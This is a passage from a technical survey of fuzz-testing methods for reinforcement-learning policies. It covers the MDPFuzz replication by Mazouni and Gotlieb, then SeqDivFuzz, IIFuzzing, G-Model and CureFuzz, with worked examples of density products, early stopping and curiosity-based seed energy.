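The code for the ablation was mostly missing. Only BipedalWalker had a coverage-free fuzzer, and it still computed every density without using the result. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about the other environments, Pang and colleagues suggested changing only MDPFuzz's condition for keeping a start. A baseline built that way still spends time computing densities it doesn't use. In the accelerated Cooperative Navigation runs, that could have left little time to execute the policy.

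Some settings in the code also differed from the paper. The mixtures had five components in ACAS Xu and one in Cooperative Navigation, while the paper's evaluation used ten. Pang and colleagues confirmed the values in the paper and said they had changed the code later for testing and debugging. They also confirmed that sampling had lasted two hours, but did not explain why the code takes a number of starts rather than a time limit.

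### The original experiments with repaired code

Mazouni and Gotlieb restored the settings from the paper, fixed the three bugs, and built each environment a coverage-free fuzzer that actually skips the density calculation. They kept the two intentional changes. Each fuzzer ran three times, with two hours of sampling and 12 hours of fuzzing, or twice as long in CARLA. They tested one model per environment and left out the CARLA policy trained by imitation.

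The coverage-free fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Cooperative Navigation. In all three, it was ahead from the start and ran as many tests in under six hours as MDPFuzz ran in 12. In the original ablation, it had stalled after four hours in ACAS Xu, but this time it did not.

The exception was CARLA, where MDPFuzz found more failures in the same time even though the coverage-free fuzzer was again faster, taking 16 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 24. If both ran at a steady speed, MDPFuzz must have found more than 1.5 times as many failures per test. This is the study's best evidence for density guidance, though it rests on three runs per fuzzer in a simulator with uncontrolled randomness.

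In Cooperative Navigation, MDPFuzz came out ahead with the original code and with a partly repaired version, as it had in the original paper, but fell behind once both bugs were fixed. The number of tests also fell by more than half, because episodes no longer began where earlier ones had ended. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the bugs were already present during the original evaluation. The matching results make that likely but don't prove it. In BipedalWalker, fixing the mutation bug made no difference to the results.

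For the other environments, they suspect that the original baseline was slow because it still computed densities. They admit this does not explain the whole pattern, and it cannot explain ACAS Xu, where the coverage-free fuzzer won clearly in their second step even with equal numbers of tests. A more likely cause is whatever unpublished rule made the original coverage-free fuzzer run out of seeds, since the re-implementation follows the pseudocode and has no such rule.

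### The same number of tests for each method

For the second step, Mazouni and Gotlieb followed the published algorithm without the two intentional changes. They also added three environments:

- **Cart Pole.** A cart has to balance a pole by moving left and right for up to 400 steps. The fuzzer mutates the starting positions and velocities of the cart and the pole. The policy fails if the pole tilts too far or the cart moves too far from the center.
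- **Lunar Lander.** A spacecraft has to land on a pad within 1,000 steps. The ground is always the same, and the fuzzer mutates only the initial force on the craft, which has a horizontal and a vertical component. The policy fails if the craft crashes or leaves the screen.
- **Taxi.** A taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination on a grid of 18 by 13 squares, within 200 steps. A mutation moves the taxi, the passenger or the destination. A collision or an invalid action, such as dropping off a passenger who is not in the taxi, counts as a failure.

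Each method ran 5,000 tests. The two fuzzers used some of these on an initial sample of 1,000 random starts, while random testing drew a new start for every test. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated each run with five random seeds, or three in CARLA. They also fixed the simulator's randomness in BipedalWalker and Lunar Lander, so that the same start always led to the same episode.

| Environment | Numbers in the test input | Equal time, repaired original code | Equal tests, re-implementation |
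|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 4 | Coverage-free fuzzer ahead | Coverage-free fuzzer ahead by 175% |
| CARLA | 406 | MDPFuzz ahead | Coverage-free fuzzer ahead by 33% |
| BipedalWalker | 15 | Coverage-free fuzzer ahead | No clear difference |
| Cooperative Navigation | 12 | Coverage-free fuzzer ahead | No clear difference |
| Cart Pole | 4 | Not run | No clear difference |
| Taxi | 4 | Not run | No clear difference |
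| Lunar Lander | 2 | Not run | No clear difference |

With the same number of tests, density guidance did not help in any environment and did harm in two. In ACAS Xu, the coverage-free fuzzer found 175% more failures, almost three times as many, although its results there varied widely from run to run. Computing densities faster would not have changed these results, because running time was not part of the comparison.

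The two CARLA results contradict each other. The versions of MDPFuzz differ in the limit on conditional densities and in how much of each sequence enters the mixtures, so the original shortcuts may have worked better than the published algorithm. With only three runs on each side, the contradiction could also be due to chance.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in all seven environments except Lunar Lander. This supports the original claim that MDPFuzz is good at finding failures. Its advantage over random testing comes from the parts it shares with the coverage-free fuzzer, namely mutation, the preference for sensitive seeds and the reward test.

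Density guidance also more than doubled the total running time in every environment except CARLA, so MDPFuzz spent longer computing densities than running the policy. CARLA's simulator is so slow that the density calculation adds relatively little to the running time, so it is a little puzzling that the coverage-free fuzzer saved eight hours in the first step. This may be partly because MDPFuzz keeps more starts, each of which requires extra episodes to measure sensitivity.

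Mazouni and Gotlieb also used t-SNE plots of the failing starts to compare the failures each method found. In BipedalWalker, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, the failures of all three methods were mixed together. In CARLA and Cooperative Navigation, random testing found failures spread over a wide area, while the fuzzers concentrated on clusters that random testing covered less. Some of the extra failures the fuzzers found in these two environments may therefore be similar to each other. The plots reduce up to 406 dimensions to two, so they are only a rough guide.

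### Searching for better settings

Mazouni and Gotlieb tested other settings in case poor ones had put MDPFuzz at a disadvantage. They first tried thresholds $\tau$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, and the results barely changed, apart from small differences in ACAS Xu.

They then tested 20 pairs of values for the number of components $K$, from 6 to 14, and the step size $\gamma$, up to 0.2. No pair was best everywhere, and in most environments the differences were negligible. Smaller values seemed to help slightly, for example $K = 8$ with $\gamma = 0.05$ in ACAS Xu and $K = 6$ with $\gamma = 0.05$ in CARLA and Cooperative Navigation.

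However, the replication only tried values of $\gamma$ larger than the original 0.01, which was an unpromising direction because a larger step makes the mixtures forget faster. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a single novel sequence of 100 states leaves all earlier states with about 0.6% of their previous influence, so the mixtures describe little more than the last novel sequence. The study did not try steps smaller than 0.01 or the shrinking steps that Cappé recommends, either of which would have let the mixtures retain more of what the fuzzer had seen.

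### Why the density says so little about novelty

Mazouni and Gotlieb had expected the threshold to matter little because they had noticed that most densities were close to either zero or infinity. They do not explain these extreme values. The likely cause is that the formula multiplies one ratio for every transition, and a long product of numbers even slightly different from 1 becomes tiny or huge.

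Suppose every ratio in a sequence is the same, and leave out the density of the initial state:

| Ratio at each transition | 100 states, as in ACAS Xu | 300 states, as in BipedalWalker | 1,000 states, as in Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1 \times 10^{-29}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-97}$ |
| 1.25 | $4 \times 10^{9}$ | $9 \times 10^{28}$ | $7 \times 10^{96}$ |

Ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 are close enough that ten components fitted to noisy data could easily give one instead of the other. Yet after 99 transitions the products differ by a factor of more than $10^{19}$. With 1,000 states, a ratio just over 2 at each transition gives a product above $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, the largest number that double-precision arithmetic can represent, so the computer returns infinity.

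This also explains why changing $\tau$ had so little effect. Raising it from 0.01 to 1.0 affects only sequences whose density lies between those values. Few sequences qualify, because the typical ratio (the geometric mean) would have to be between about 0.955 and 1 for a sequence of 100 states, and between about 0.995 and 1 for 1,000 states.

Episode length and units of measurement can therefore outweigh any real novelty. If the ratios are usually above 1, extra steps raise an episode's density and make it look more familiar, but if they are usually below 1, extra steps make it look more novel. Changing units can move all the ratios from one side of 1 to the other, as in the earlier example of centimeters and meters.

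More accurate mixtures would not solve the problem with units. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine methods that, like MDPFuzz, treat a point as unusual when its density falls below a threshold. They show that changing the data's coordinates changes the densities, even if the model is perfect, and can give common points lower densities than rare ones. Low density therefore identifies unusual points only if there is some reason to prefer the coordinates used to record the data.

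When nearly all densities are close to zero, nearly every start passes the density test. MDPFuzz then keeps almost every start that does not fail, and the reward test no longer filters anything. If nearly all densities are huge, no start passes, and MDPFuzz behaves like the coverage-free fuzzer but runs more slowly. The first case could explain the loss in ACAS Xu, where the pool may have filled with starts that were moving away from failure. The second would produce a tie with equal tests, as in five of the seven environments. Counting the starts that passed the density test would show which case applied in each environment.

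A partial remedy would be to take the logarithm of the density, divide it by the number of transitions, and keep the start if the result is low compared with other recent sequences. Dividing removes most of the effect of length. Switching from meters to centimeters shifts all the results by about the same amount, so their order stays the same. This would not fully answer Le Lan and Dinh's objection, since more complex changes of coordinates could still alter the order. The replication tested the published formula and did not try a version like this.

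### Cart Pole and Lunar Lander

The fuzzers' success in Cart Pole suggests that sensitivity contributes much to their performance. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that all successful episodes in Cart Pole earn the same reward. If that also holds for the version in the replication, a mutated start that succeeds cannot earn less than a successful seed, so the reward test would reject it and the coverage-free fuzzer would hardly ever add to its initial sample.

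The fuzzer would still have useful guidance. If a start and its nudged version both succeed, their rewards are equal and the sensitivity is zero, so the fuzzer picks only seeds for which at least one of the two episodes failed. These seeds lie in or next to a region of failures, and mutating them is a good way to find more. Density guidance could add novel starts to the pool, but those with zero sensitivity would stay there unused. That would explain why the fuzzers beat random testing in Cart Pole and why they tied with each other.

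The Lunar Lander result, where the fuzzers only matched random testing, is harder to explain. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that failures were spread evenly over the possible starts, so that mutating a seed near one failure would be no better than drawing a new start at random. The input is only two numbers, each between −1,000 and 1,000, so they checked this directly by running the policy from four million evenly spaced starts and mapping the failures.

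The map showed that they were wrong. Failures clustered in some areas, including one corner of the map, and a fuzzer should be able to exploit such clustering. The researchers describe the result as a limitation of searching by mutation but do not determine its cause.

The rarity of failures may be part of the explanation. About 0.5% of starts fail, so 5,000 random tests should find around 25 failures, and the initial sample of 1,000 starts should contain about five. Clusters can also be sparse. If failures were four times as common in some area as overall, 98% of the starts there would still be safe. Lin and colleagues distinguish failures that form solid blocks from failures at scattered points, and small mutations mainly help find failures in blocks.

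Sensitivity may also be a poor guide to failures here. Successful landings earn different rewards depending on, for example, how much fuel the craft uses. If a small change to the start makes a safe landing less efficient, the start gets a high sensitivity even if no failure is nearby. This cannot happen in Cart Pole, where only failures can change the reward.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence against MDPFuzz's density model is strong for runs of 5,000 tests but weaker for long runs. Long runs matter because the original argument was that novelty helps once a greedy search has become stuck. Pang and colleagues reported that the advantage in ACAS Xu appeared only after four hours. Their 12-hour runs covered about 161,500 mutated starts on average, and at that speed 5,000 tests take about 22 minutes. The first step of the replication also included 12-hour runs, and the coverage-free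 fuzzer did better in those too, but they used the altered density calculation from the original code.

The re-implementation may also have the weighting problem in DynEM, since Mazouni and Gotlieb followed the paper and its supplementary material strictly. If they therefore used weights that do not add up to 1, their mixtures would have learned almost nothing from the most unusual states. The result would still count against the algorithm as published, but it would be weaker evidence of what a correct density model could do.

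The 2024 replication recommends simpler methods, such as the coverage-free fuzzer, over MDPFuzz's density model, but calls for more research before extending this conclusion to coverage guidance in general. That caution is warranted, because the study only compared one novelty measure with using none, and tested one policy per environment. It also did not include a fuzzer that keeps extra starts at random, so it cannot separate the effect of a poor novelty measure from that of a larger pool.

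They also released their code as a Python package (PyPI, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*). The package can test any policy with random testing or with fuzzing, with or without density guidance, once the user has written functions to generate, mutate and execute test inputs. Because density guidance is optional, the name "MDPFuzz" is ambiguous in later work. Kang and colleagues, for instance, cite the replication as their reason for using an updated version of MDPFuzz, but do not say whether density guidance was on.

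## SeqDivFuzz and G-Model: stopping repetitive episodes and generating unusual starts

MDPFuzz can apply its density test only after the policy has run a whole episode, so a repetitive episode takes as long as a novel one. *Fuzzing with Sequence Diversity Inference for Sequential Decision-Making Model Testing* (Wang et al., 2023) introduced SeqDivFuzz, which estimates an episode's novelty while it is still running and stops it if it resembles earlier ones. G-Model, published the same year, trains a generator to propose starting states and measures novelty only in the state where each episode ends.

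### Comparing a running episode with golden sequences

SeqDivFuzz keeps a sample of state sequences, called *golden sequences*. According to Kang and colleagues, a Siamese network estimates how similar the running episode is to these sequences, and a *k-voting* rule then determines whether the episode stops or continues.

A Siamese network consists of two copies of one neural network with identical weights. Each copy converts one input into a short list of numbers, and the distance $d$ between the two lists measures how different the inputs are. The network learns from labeled pairs, with $y = 1$ for a similar pair and $y = 0$ for a different one. A common loss function for this kind of training is

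$$L = y\,d^2 + (1-y)\,\max(0,\; c-d)^2$$

where $c$ is the distance that different pairs should keep. Let $c$ be 2. A similar pair at distance 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and training pulls the two closer together. A different pair at the same distance has a loss of 2.25, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 2.

Before the network can stop repetitive episodes, the tester must run many episodes, pair them up and label the pairs. These labels determine what counts as novel. If they are based on the average difference between states, one sharp swerve in a long drive barely affects them, and the network learns to ignore swerves. The network is also least reliable on sequences unlike its training data, which are the most important ones for a novelty measure to recognize.

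A small golden sample limits the number of comparisons. With ten stored sequences, even the slow distance code that Pang and colleagues timed in CARLA would need only about half a second per episode. But an episode can still repeat an earlier one that the sample leaves out.

Voting makes the decision less dependent on any single comparison. Suppose the fuzzer compares the running episode with five golden sequences and counts a distance below 1 as a vote to stop. Distances of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1 give three votes out of five, so under a majority rule the episode stops. If each comparison were wrong 20% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because all five comparisons use the same network and the same running episode. A majority rule also lets an episode continue if it closely repeats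 one rare golden sequence, because it gets only one vote to stop.

### When stopping early pays

If a walker's episodes last 300 steps and 2% of them end in a fall, a tester with 300,000 steps of simulation can run 1,000 full episodes and find about 20 falls. If the fuzzer checks every episode at step 50 and stops 60% of them, the average length drops to 150 steps, and the tester can start 2,000 episodes with the same number of simulation steps. Only 800 of those run to the end, so the number of falls found depends on which episodes the fuzzer stops.

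| Episodes that the fuzzer stops | Falls found if checking takes no time | Falls found if each check takes as long as 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A random 60%, when all falls happen after step 50 | 16 | 13 |
| A random 60%, when falls are spread evenly over the episode | 20 | 17 |
| 60% that would go on to fall a third as often as the average episode | 32 | 27 |
| 60% that would never fall | 40 | 33 |

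Stopping at random when failures come late is worse than not stopping at all, because the fuzzer pays for the first 50 steps of 1,200 episodes and gets nothing in return. More generally, if checking is free, stopping pays when the skipped steps contain fewer failures per step than an average step does:

$$\frac{f}{M-m} < \frac{h}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the full length of an episode, $m$ is the step at which the fuzzer stops it, $h$ is the ordinary hit rate, and $f$ is the share of stopped episodes that would have failed later. In the example, $f$ has to be below 1.67%.

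SeqDivFuzz stops episodes that look familiar, but these are not always safe. They often are, since most episodes succeed and a typical golden sequence probably ends well. In BipedalWalker, however, every episode begins with the same pose on flat ground. If a mutation adds a stump further on, a deterministic policy will walk exactly as it did before until the stump comes within range of the laser. A check before that point cannot distinguish the dangerous terrain from the safe one, however good the network is. In CARLA, by contrast, moving a nearby car can change what the policy observes from the first step.

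Counting falls is a slightly unfair way to judge SeqDivFuzz, which aims for diversity. If a golden sequence ends in a fall and the fuzzer stops an episode that would have ended in the same fall, the tester loses only a duplicate. This is true only if the rest of the episode would also have been similar, which the network has to infer from the episode's beginning.

Check time matters most in fast simulators. In Kang and colleagues' 12-hour runs, random testing took about 0.1 seconds per test in BipedalWalker and 18 seconds in CARLA. Stopping a BipedalWalker episode at step 50 of 300 therefore saves about 0.08 seconds, and the fuzzer gains nothing unless all its comparisons take less time than that. Stopping a CARLA episode at step 50 of 200 could save nearly 14 seconds, though it doesn't save the time needed to set up the scene.

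SeqDivFuzz executed 13% fewer tests than random testing in CARLA, even though early stopping should help there, and only a sixtieth as many in BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues attribute this to time-consuming coverage calculations. They also report that SeqDivFuzz discards so many seeds that it ran out well before the 12 hours were up in MountainCar and BipedalWalker.

Stopping episodes early also makes it harder to decide which starts to keep. A stopped episode has no final verdict from the oracle, and its total reward covers only the steps completed before the stop. A robot that walks well for 50 steps gets less total reward than one that walks well for 300, so MDPFuzz's reward test would wrongly rate the shorter episode as worse and keep its start. A fuzzer that stops episodes has to compare rewards over the same number of steps or discard the starts of stopped episodes, which leaves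 fewer seeds.

### Stopping episodes that are unlikely to fail

*Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three of SeqDivFuzz's four authors, presents IIFuzzing, a system with a more direct criterion for stopping episodes. IIFuzzing learns to predict which episodes will not end in a failure, called *inert* episodes, and stops them. In four common test configurations, it found 16.7% to 54.5% more failures in the same time than the latest fuzzing method for sequential decision-making policies, and the failures were more diverse.

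Gains of this size are plausible. Stopping 17% of episodes at step 50 of 300 would produce the smaller gain, and stopping 42% would produce the larger one, if checking took no time and no failures were lost. The real system presumably stops more episodes and loses some failures. Predicting failure also fits the inequality above better than measuring resemblance does, because it is aimed directly at making $f$ small.

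When only 2% of episodes fail, a predictor that labels every episode inert is right 98% of the time but useless for finding failures. The fuzzer also has no record of whether a stopped episode would have failed, so if the predictor wrongly labels some kind of failure as inert, the fuzzer will stop every episode of that kind and the mistake will go unnoticed. Running a random few percent of the supposedly inert episodes to the end would give an estimate of how many failures the fuzzer is missing and take only a little extra time.

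### Generating starts with a diffusion model

G-Model aims to choose better starts, not to save time on individual episodes. *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) produces test inputs with a diffusion model instead of mutation. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples, so it can turn pure noise into a new example step by step.

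In the standard form of training, the computer takes a real example $x_0$, here a starting situation written as a list of numbers, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\epsilon$$

As the noise level $n$ increases, $\bar\alpha_n$ falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The network receives $x_n$ and $n$ and predicts $\epsilon$. For example, suppose one of the numbers in a start is 2, $\bar\alpha_n$ is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5. The mixture is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 1.3. If the network correctly predicts −0.5, subtracting 0.6 × (−0.5) and dividing by 0.8 recovers the original 2. To make a new start, the generator begins with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

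To predict the noise well, the generator has to learn from examples what ordinary starts look like, including how their numbers depend on each other. For instance, two cars should not occupy the same piece of road. Mutation ignores such relationships, so a fuzzer that moves cars at random has to check each result. Li and colleagues say their generator adapts easily to different search spaces and ensures that test cases are practical and valid.

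"Ensures" is probably too strong, because a diffusion model makes overlapping cars rare but nothing in its training forbids them. A start can also look ordinary and still make a crash unavoidable. Kang and colleagues did not assume that any system's starts were valid, and counted a failure only if a second, more robust policy succeeded from the same start. The generator's advantage over mutation also depends on how complicated the starts are. In MountainCar, the fuzzer varies a single number, so the generator has no relationships between values to learn.

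A generator trained only on ordinary starts would amount to a slow form of random testing. G-Model therefore goes through a second stage of training, in which, as Kang and colleagues describe it, the generator receives a reward for the novelty of the final state. Tuning of this kind repeats a cycle:

1. Generate a batch of starts.
2. Run the policy from each one and record the state in which the episode ends.
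3. Give each start a higher score the less its final state resembles earlier ones.
4. Adjust the generator so that high-scoring starts become more likely.

The system stores what it learns about promising starts in the generator's weights, so it never has to pick and mutate individual seeds. The tuned generator can produce a start unlike any the policy has faced, whereas a mutation stays close to one known start. But training the generator adds a second learning problem to the testing, and the scores the generator learns from change as testing proceeds. A car ending up sideways against a barrier earns a high score the first time but not the fiftieth, so the generator has to keep changing.

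The two stages of training also conflict. With too little tuning, the generator keeps producing ordinary starts, which a good policy handles, but too much tuning may make it lose what it learned about ordinary starts and stop producing valid ones, which was the reason for using it. Kang and colleagues recommend G-Model for finding rare failures in complex simulators when a tester has time for long offline runs. This fits the method, which should work best when its starts are unusual but still possible.

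### Scoring only the final state

He, Yang and colleagues introduced the rival system CureFuzz in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2024). They object that G-Model's measure, a form of topological similarity, covers only an episode's final state. This leaves out all the earlier interactions between the policy and its environment, which can number in the hundreds.

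In driving, for example, one car may reach its destination smoothly while another brakes late, misses a pedestrian by a few centimeters, recovers and stops at the same place. Because their final states are the same, the second drive does not count as novel, although its initial state would be a good place to start looking for a collision. Failures with different causes can also end alike. A car may hit a fence because it turned too late or accelerated too early, and its position and speed on impact may not show which.

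The measure can also make a routine episode look novel. In Kang and colleagues' version of CARLA, the test input includes the destination, so sending the car somewhere new produces a new final state even if the drive is routine. In BipedalWalker, an episode that ends at a fixed step limit stops the robot mid-stride. A slightly slower walk leaves its legs in a different position, and the final state may look new for that reason alone.

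Still, comparing only final states has advantages. In Pang and colleagues' CARLA setting, a final state has 17 numbers to compare, while a whole sequence has 1,700. It also avoids a long product of ratios that can drift toward zero or infinity. In tasks with a fixed goal, final states may also be more closely linked to failure than whole sequences are. Every successful MountainCar episode ends with the car just past position 0.5, whatever swings it took to get there, and a car that ends anywhere else has failed. Measuring novelty at the end therefore mostly rewards failures rather than the new ways of succeeding that a whole-sequence measure would reward.

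G-Model did not benefit from this in the 2026 comparison, where its hit rate in MountainCar was about half that of random testing. Failures may have stopped being novel once the generator had produced a few, which would have removed the reward for finding more. Or the first stage of training may have drawn the generator toward the most typical starts, which are seldom difficult. Comparing the tuned generator with an untuned copy would distinguish between these explanations.

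### Baselines

Li and colleagues evaluated G-Model on five widely used benchmarks, including autonomous driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games. They report that it found more diverse and more influential failures than state-of-the-art techniques of the time, and that retraining on those failures made policies more robust than a baseline method did. SeqDivFuzz's original evaluation also emphasized diversity but, according to Kang and colleagues, did not examine whether the failures could help improve a policy.

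Claims like these depend heavily on the choice of baseline. MDPFuzz was the obvious baseline in 2023, and the replication that cast doubt on its density guidance did not appear until 2024. A new system could therefore have beaten MDPFuzz even if its own novelty measure contributed nothing. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues remarked that few studies compared the available testing techniques with each other, and Kang and colleagues add that many leave out even random testing.

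Comparing a system with random testing shows whether it is worth its overhead, and comparing it with a coverage-free fuzzer shows whether it improves on simple mutation guided by reward and sensitivity. SeqDivFuzz also needs to be compared with a version that stops the same share of episodes at random, because a faster fuzzer may find more failures even if its similarity measure is useless. When Kang and colleagues included random testing, it found more failures than SeqDivFuzz in all three of their environments and more than G-Model in all but CARLA.

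## CureFuzz: novelty measured by prediction error

CureFuzz keeps MDPFuzz's loop but measures novelty by prediction error. As it runs, it trains a small neural network on every state the policy visits, and it counts a state as novel if the network's prediction error on that state is high. According to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz in all five models that MDPFuzz was built to test, and more than G-Model in four of them.

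### Random network distillation

The method comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers developed it to train policies in games that rarely give rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. A policy that tries actions at random hardly ever gets one, so it has little to learn from. An *exploration bonus* helps by adding an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If a game has few states, the programmer can count the visits $n$ to each one and give a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But when the state is an image, almost every state occurs only once, so the counts can't distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

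Another kind of bonus rewards the policy when a model fails to predict the next state. This works until the policy finds something inherently unpredictable. OpenAI demonstrated the problem by putting an agent in a maze with a television that showed random channels. The agent can get stuck watching the television because each new picture earns another bonus.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided this by inventing a prediction problem that involves no chance. A *target network* $T$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each state $s$ into a list of numbers. A second network, the *predictor* $P$, receives the same state and learns to output the same numbers. The bonus is the squared error:

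$$\lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2$$

The target's numbers have no meaning, but the predictor can match them only for states similar to those it has trained on. Suppose the target outputs 0.8 for a car braking hard at an intersection, and the predictor outputs 0.2. The squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. After the predictor has trained on several episodes with similar braking, it outputs 0.7, and the error falls to $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

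This relies on the target network giving similar outputs for similar states. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from CureFuzz's developers, points out that even a network with random weights is a continuous function, so nearby states have nearby outputs. Training the predictor on one state therefore improves its predictions for neighboring states. If each state had an unrelated random output, the prediction error would be about equally large for every unseen state, even one close to states already seen.

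Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of those examples grew. The experiment also showed that the predictor did not learn to copy the target perfectly everywhere, which would have made every state look familiar.

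In Montezuma's Revenge, policies trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. With the game's rewards added, the best policy often found 22. The bonus also rose sharply when the player lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. This is encouraging for testing because a good policy is rarely in danger, so its near misses may well look novel.

However, the bonus has less influence in a fuzzer than in training. A policy in training learns to seek the bonus at every step, but a policy under test no longer learns, so the fuzzer can use novelty only to choose starting situations. Novelty is also a better guide in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must enter new rooms to progress, than in driving, where new states don't necessarily bring a car closer to a collision.

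### The curiosity score of an episode

CureFuzz's curiosity score for a starting state is the average prediction error over all states in the resulting episode. The algorithm runs the episode first, then measures how closely the predictor's output matches the target's for each state the policy visited. This is simpler than the mechanism described in the paper's introduction, which predicts the states that will follow.

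Averaging avoids the worst problem with MDPFuzz's density, which is that a product of 300 ratios tends toward zero or infinity. An average of 300 errors stays on the same scale as an average of 100. But averaging also dilutes short events. If 99 of 100 states have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 0.36, the average is 0.0135, barely above the 0.01 of a routine episode. If 20 states have an error of 0.36, the average is 0.08. He, Yang and colleagues had criticized G-Model for ignoring a near miss in the middle of a drive. CureFuzz includes the near miss in its score, but a near miss that lasts only a step or two has little effect. The highest error in the episode would be a more sensitive measure, but a noisier one.

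The score also does not depend on the order of the states. MDPFuzz can detect a rare jump between two common states because it estimates the density of pairs of successive states. CureFuzz scores each state on its own, so it misses such a jump unless the state itself contains a sign of it, such as an unusual speed.

The predictor trains on every new episode, including those that end in failure, so similar episodes gradually score as less novel. In the published pseudocode, this training begins only after the two hours of random sampling. The predictor is therefore untrained when fuzzing starts, and even ordinary driving scores as novel at first. The pseudocode also never recalculates a seed's score, so a seed that was novel in the first hour keeps its high score in the tenth, even after the predictor has trained on episodes from hundreds of similar seeds.

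Small implementation details can matter a great deal with this method. OpenAI reports that they made the difference between an agent that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and one that could pass the first level. Burda and colleagues call it crucial to put all inputs on a common scale, because the target's frozen weights cannot adapt. He, Yang and colleagues describe a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, but no rescaling of inputs. Without rescaling, a position measured in hundreds of meters would outweigh a steering angle between −1 and 1, and the curiosity score, like MDPFuzz's density, would depend on the choice of units.

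### Choosing seeds and keeping new ones

In MDPFuzz, novelty affects only which starts enter the pool. In CureFuzz, it also affects which seeds the fuzzer picks. Each seed has an *energy*, and the fuzzer picks seeds with probability proportional to it:

$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma r'$$

Here $r$ is the total reward, $i$ is the curiosity score, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are scaling factors. To obtain $r'$, the fuzzer slightly changes the starting state, runs the policy again, and measures the distance between the final states of the two episodes. He, Yang and colleagues call $r'$ "robustness", although a high value means that a small change at the start led to a very different final state. Computing $r'$ requires an extra episode, as MDPFuzz's sensitivity does. The measure also compares only final states, as G-Model does, so it misses earlier differences between the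 episodes.

Take two seeds that both have a reward of 1 and an $r'$ of 0.5, and set all scaling factors to 1. One is novel, with a curiosity score of 0.36, and the other is familiar, with a score of 0.01:

$$E_{\text{novel}} = e^{-1} + e^{0.36} + 0.5 \approx 0.37 + 1.43 + 0.5 = 2.30$$
$$E_{\text{familiar}} = e^{-1} + e^{0.01} + 0.5 \approx 0.37 + 1.01 + 0.5 = 1.88$$

The fuzzer picks the novel seed about 23% more often. If both seeds instead have a reward of −10, the first term becomes $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$ and the energies are about 22,028.4 and 22,028.0, so novelty makes no practical difference. If the familiar seed has a reward of −10 and the novel one still has a reward of 1, the fuzzer picks the familiar seed about 9,600 times as often.

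Rewards in BipedalWalker are much larger than this. A robot that falls early can end with a reward near −100, and $e^{100}$ is about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. The pseudocode puts every randomly sampled start into the initial pool without checking for failures. With $\alpha = 1$, if just one of these starts led to an early fall, the fuzzer would mutate almost nothing else. For robots that walk well and earn 200 or 300 points, the reward term is practically zero, so it doesn't help separate good walks from mediocre ones.

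Sensible scaling factors prevent this. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the reward term ranges from about 0.05 at 300 points to 2.7 at −100. With $\beta = 10$, the novel seed in the first example would have 19 times the energy of the familiar one. But the factors have to suit each environment's rewards and prediction errors, and He, Yang and colleagues do not give the values they used.

CureFuzz uses the same rule as MDPFuzz for keeping starts, with curiosity in place of density. A mutated start that does not fail enters the pool if its curiosity score is above a preset threshold or its total reward is lower than the seed's.

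A fixed threshold is awkward because prediction errors shrink as the predictor learns, so a threshold that works in the first hour may reject almost everything by the last. The 2026 system by He and colleagues looks for starts where a second policy earns more reward than the tested one. Instead of using a fixed threshold, it requires the score to be above the pool's average. Its energy formula includes novelty without an exponential but keeps the exponential for the difference in reward between the two policies, so a large difference can still outweigh novelty.

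### The original results

He, Yang and colleagues tested the same five models as the MDPFuzz paper, with 12 hours of fuzzing per run. Sampling took two hours, or less in the two fastest environments. The table shows the average number of failures over five runs. The last column comes from an ablation without the curiosity score.

| Model | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
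|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found between 46% and 422% more failures than MDPFuzz. These differences are too large to come from chance variation between runs. For the CARLA reinforcement-learning policy, for example, the 95% margins of error are 38 failures for CureFuzz and 23 for MDPFuzz.

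In Cooperative Navigation, G-Model found more than twice as many failures as CureFuzz. When He, Yang and colleagues plotted the agents' starting positions in the failing episodes, G-Model's were concentrated at the edges of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. G-Model apparently found a region that produced many failures and kept testing there, so its higher count may be less useful to a tester who wants many kinds of failure.

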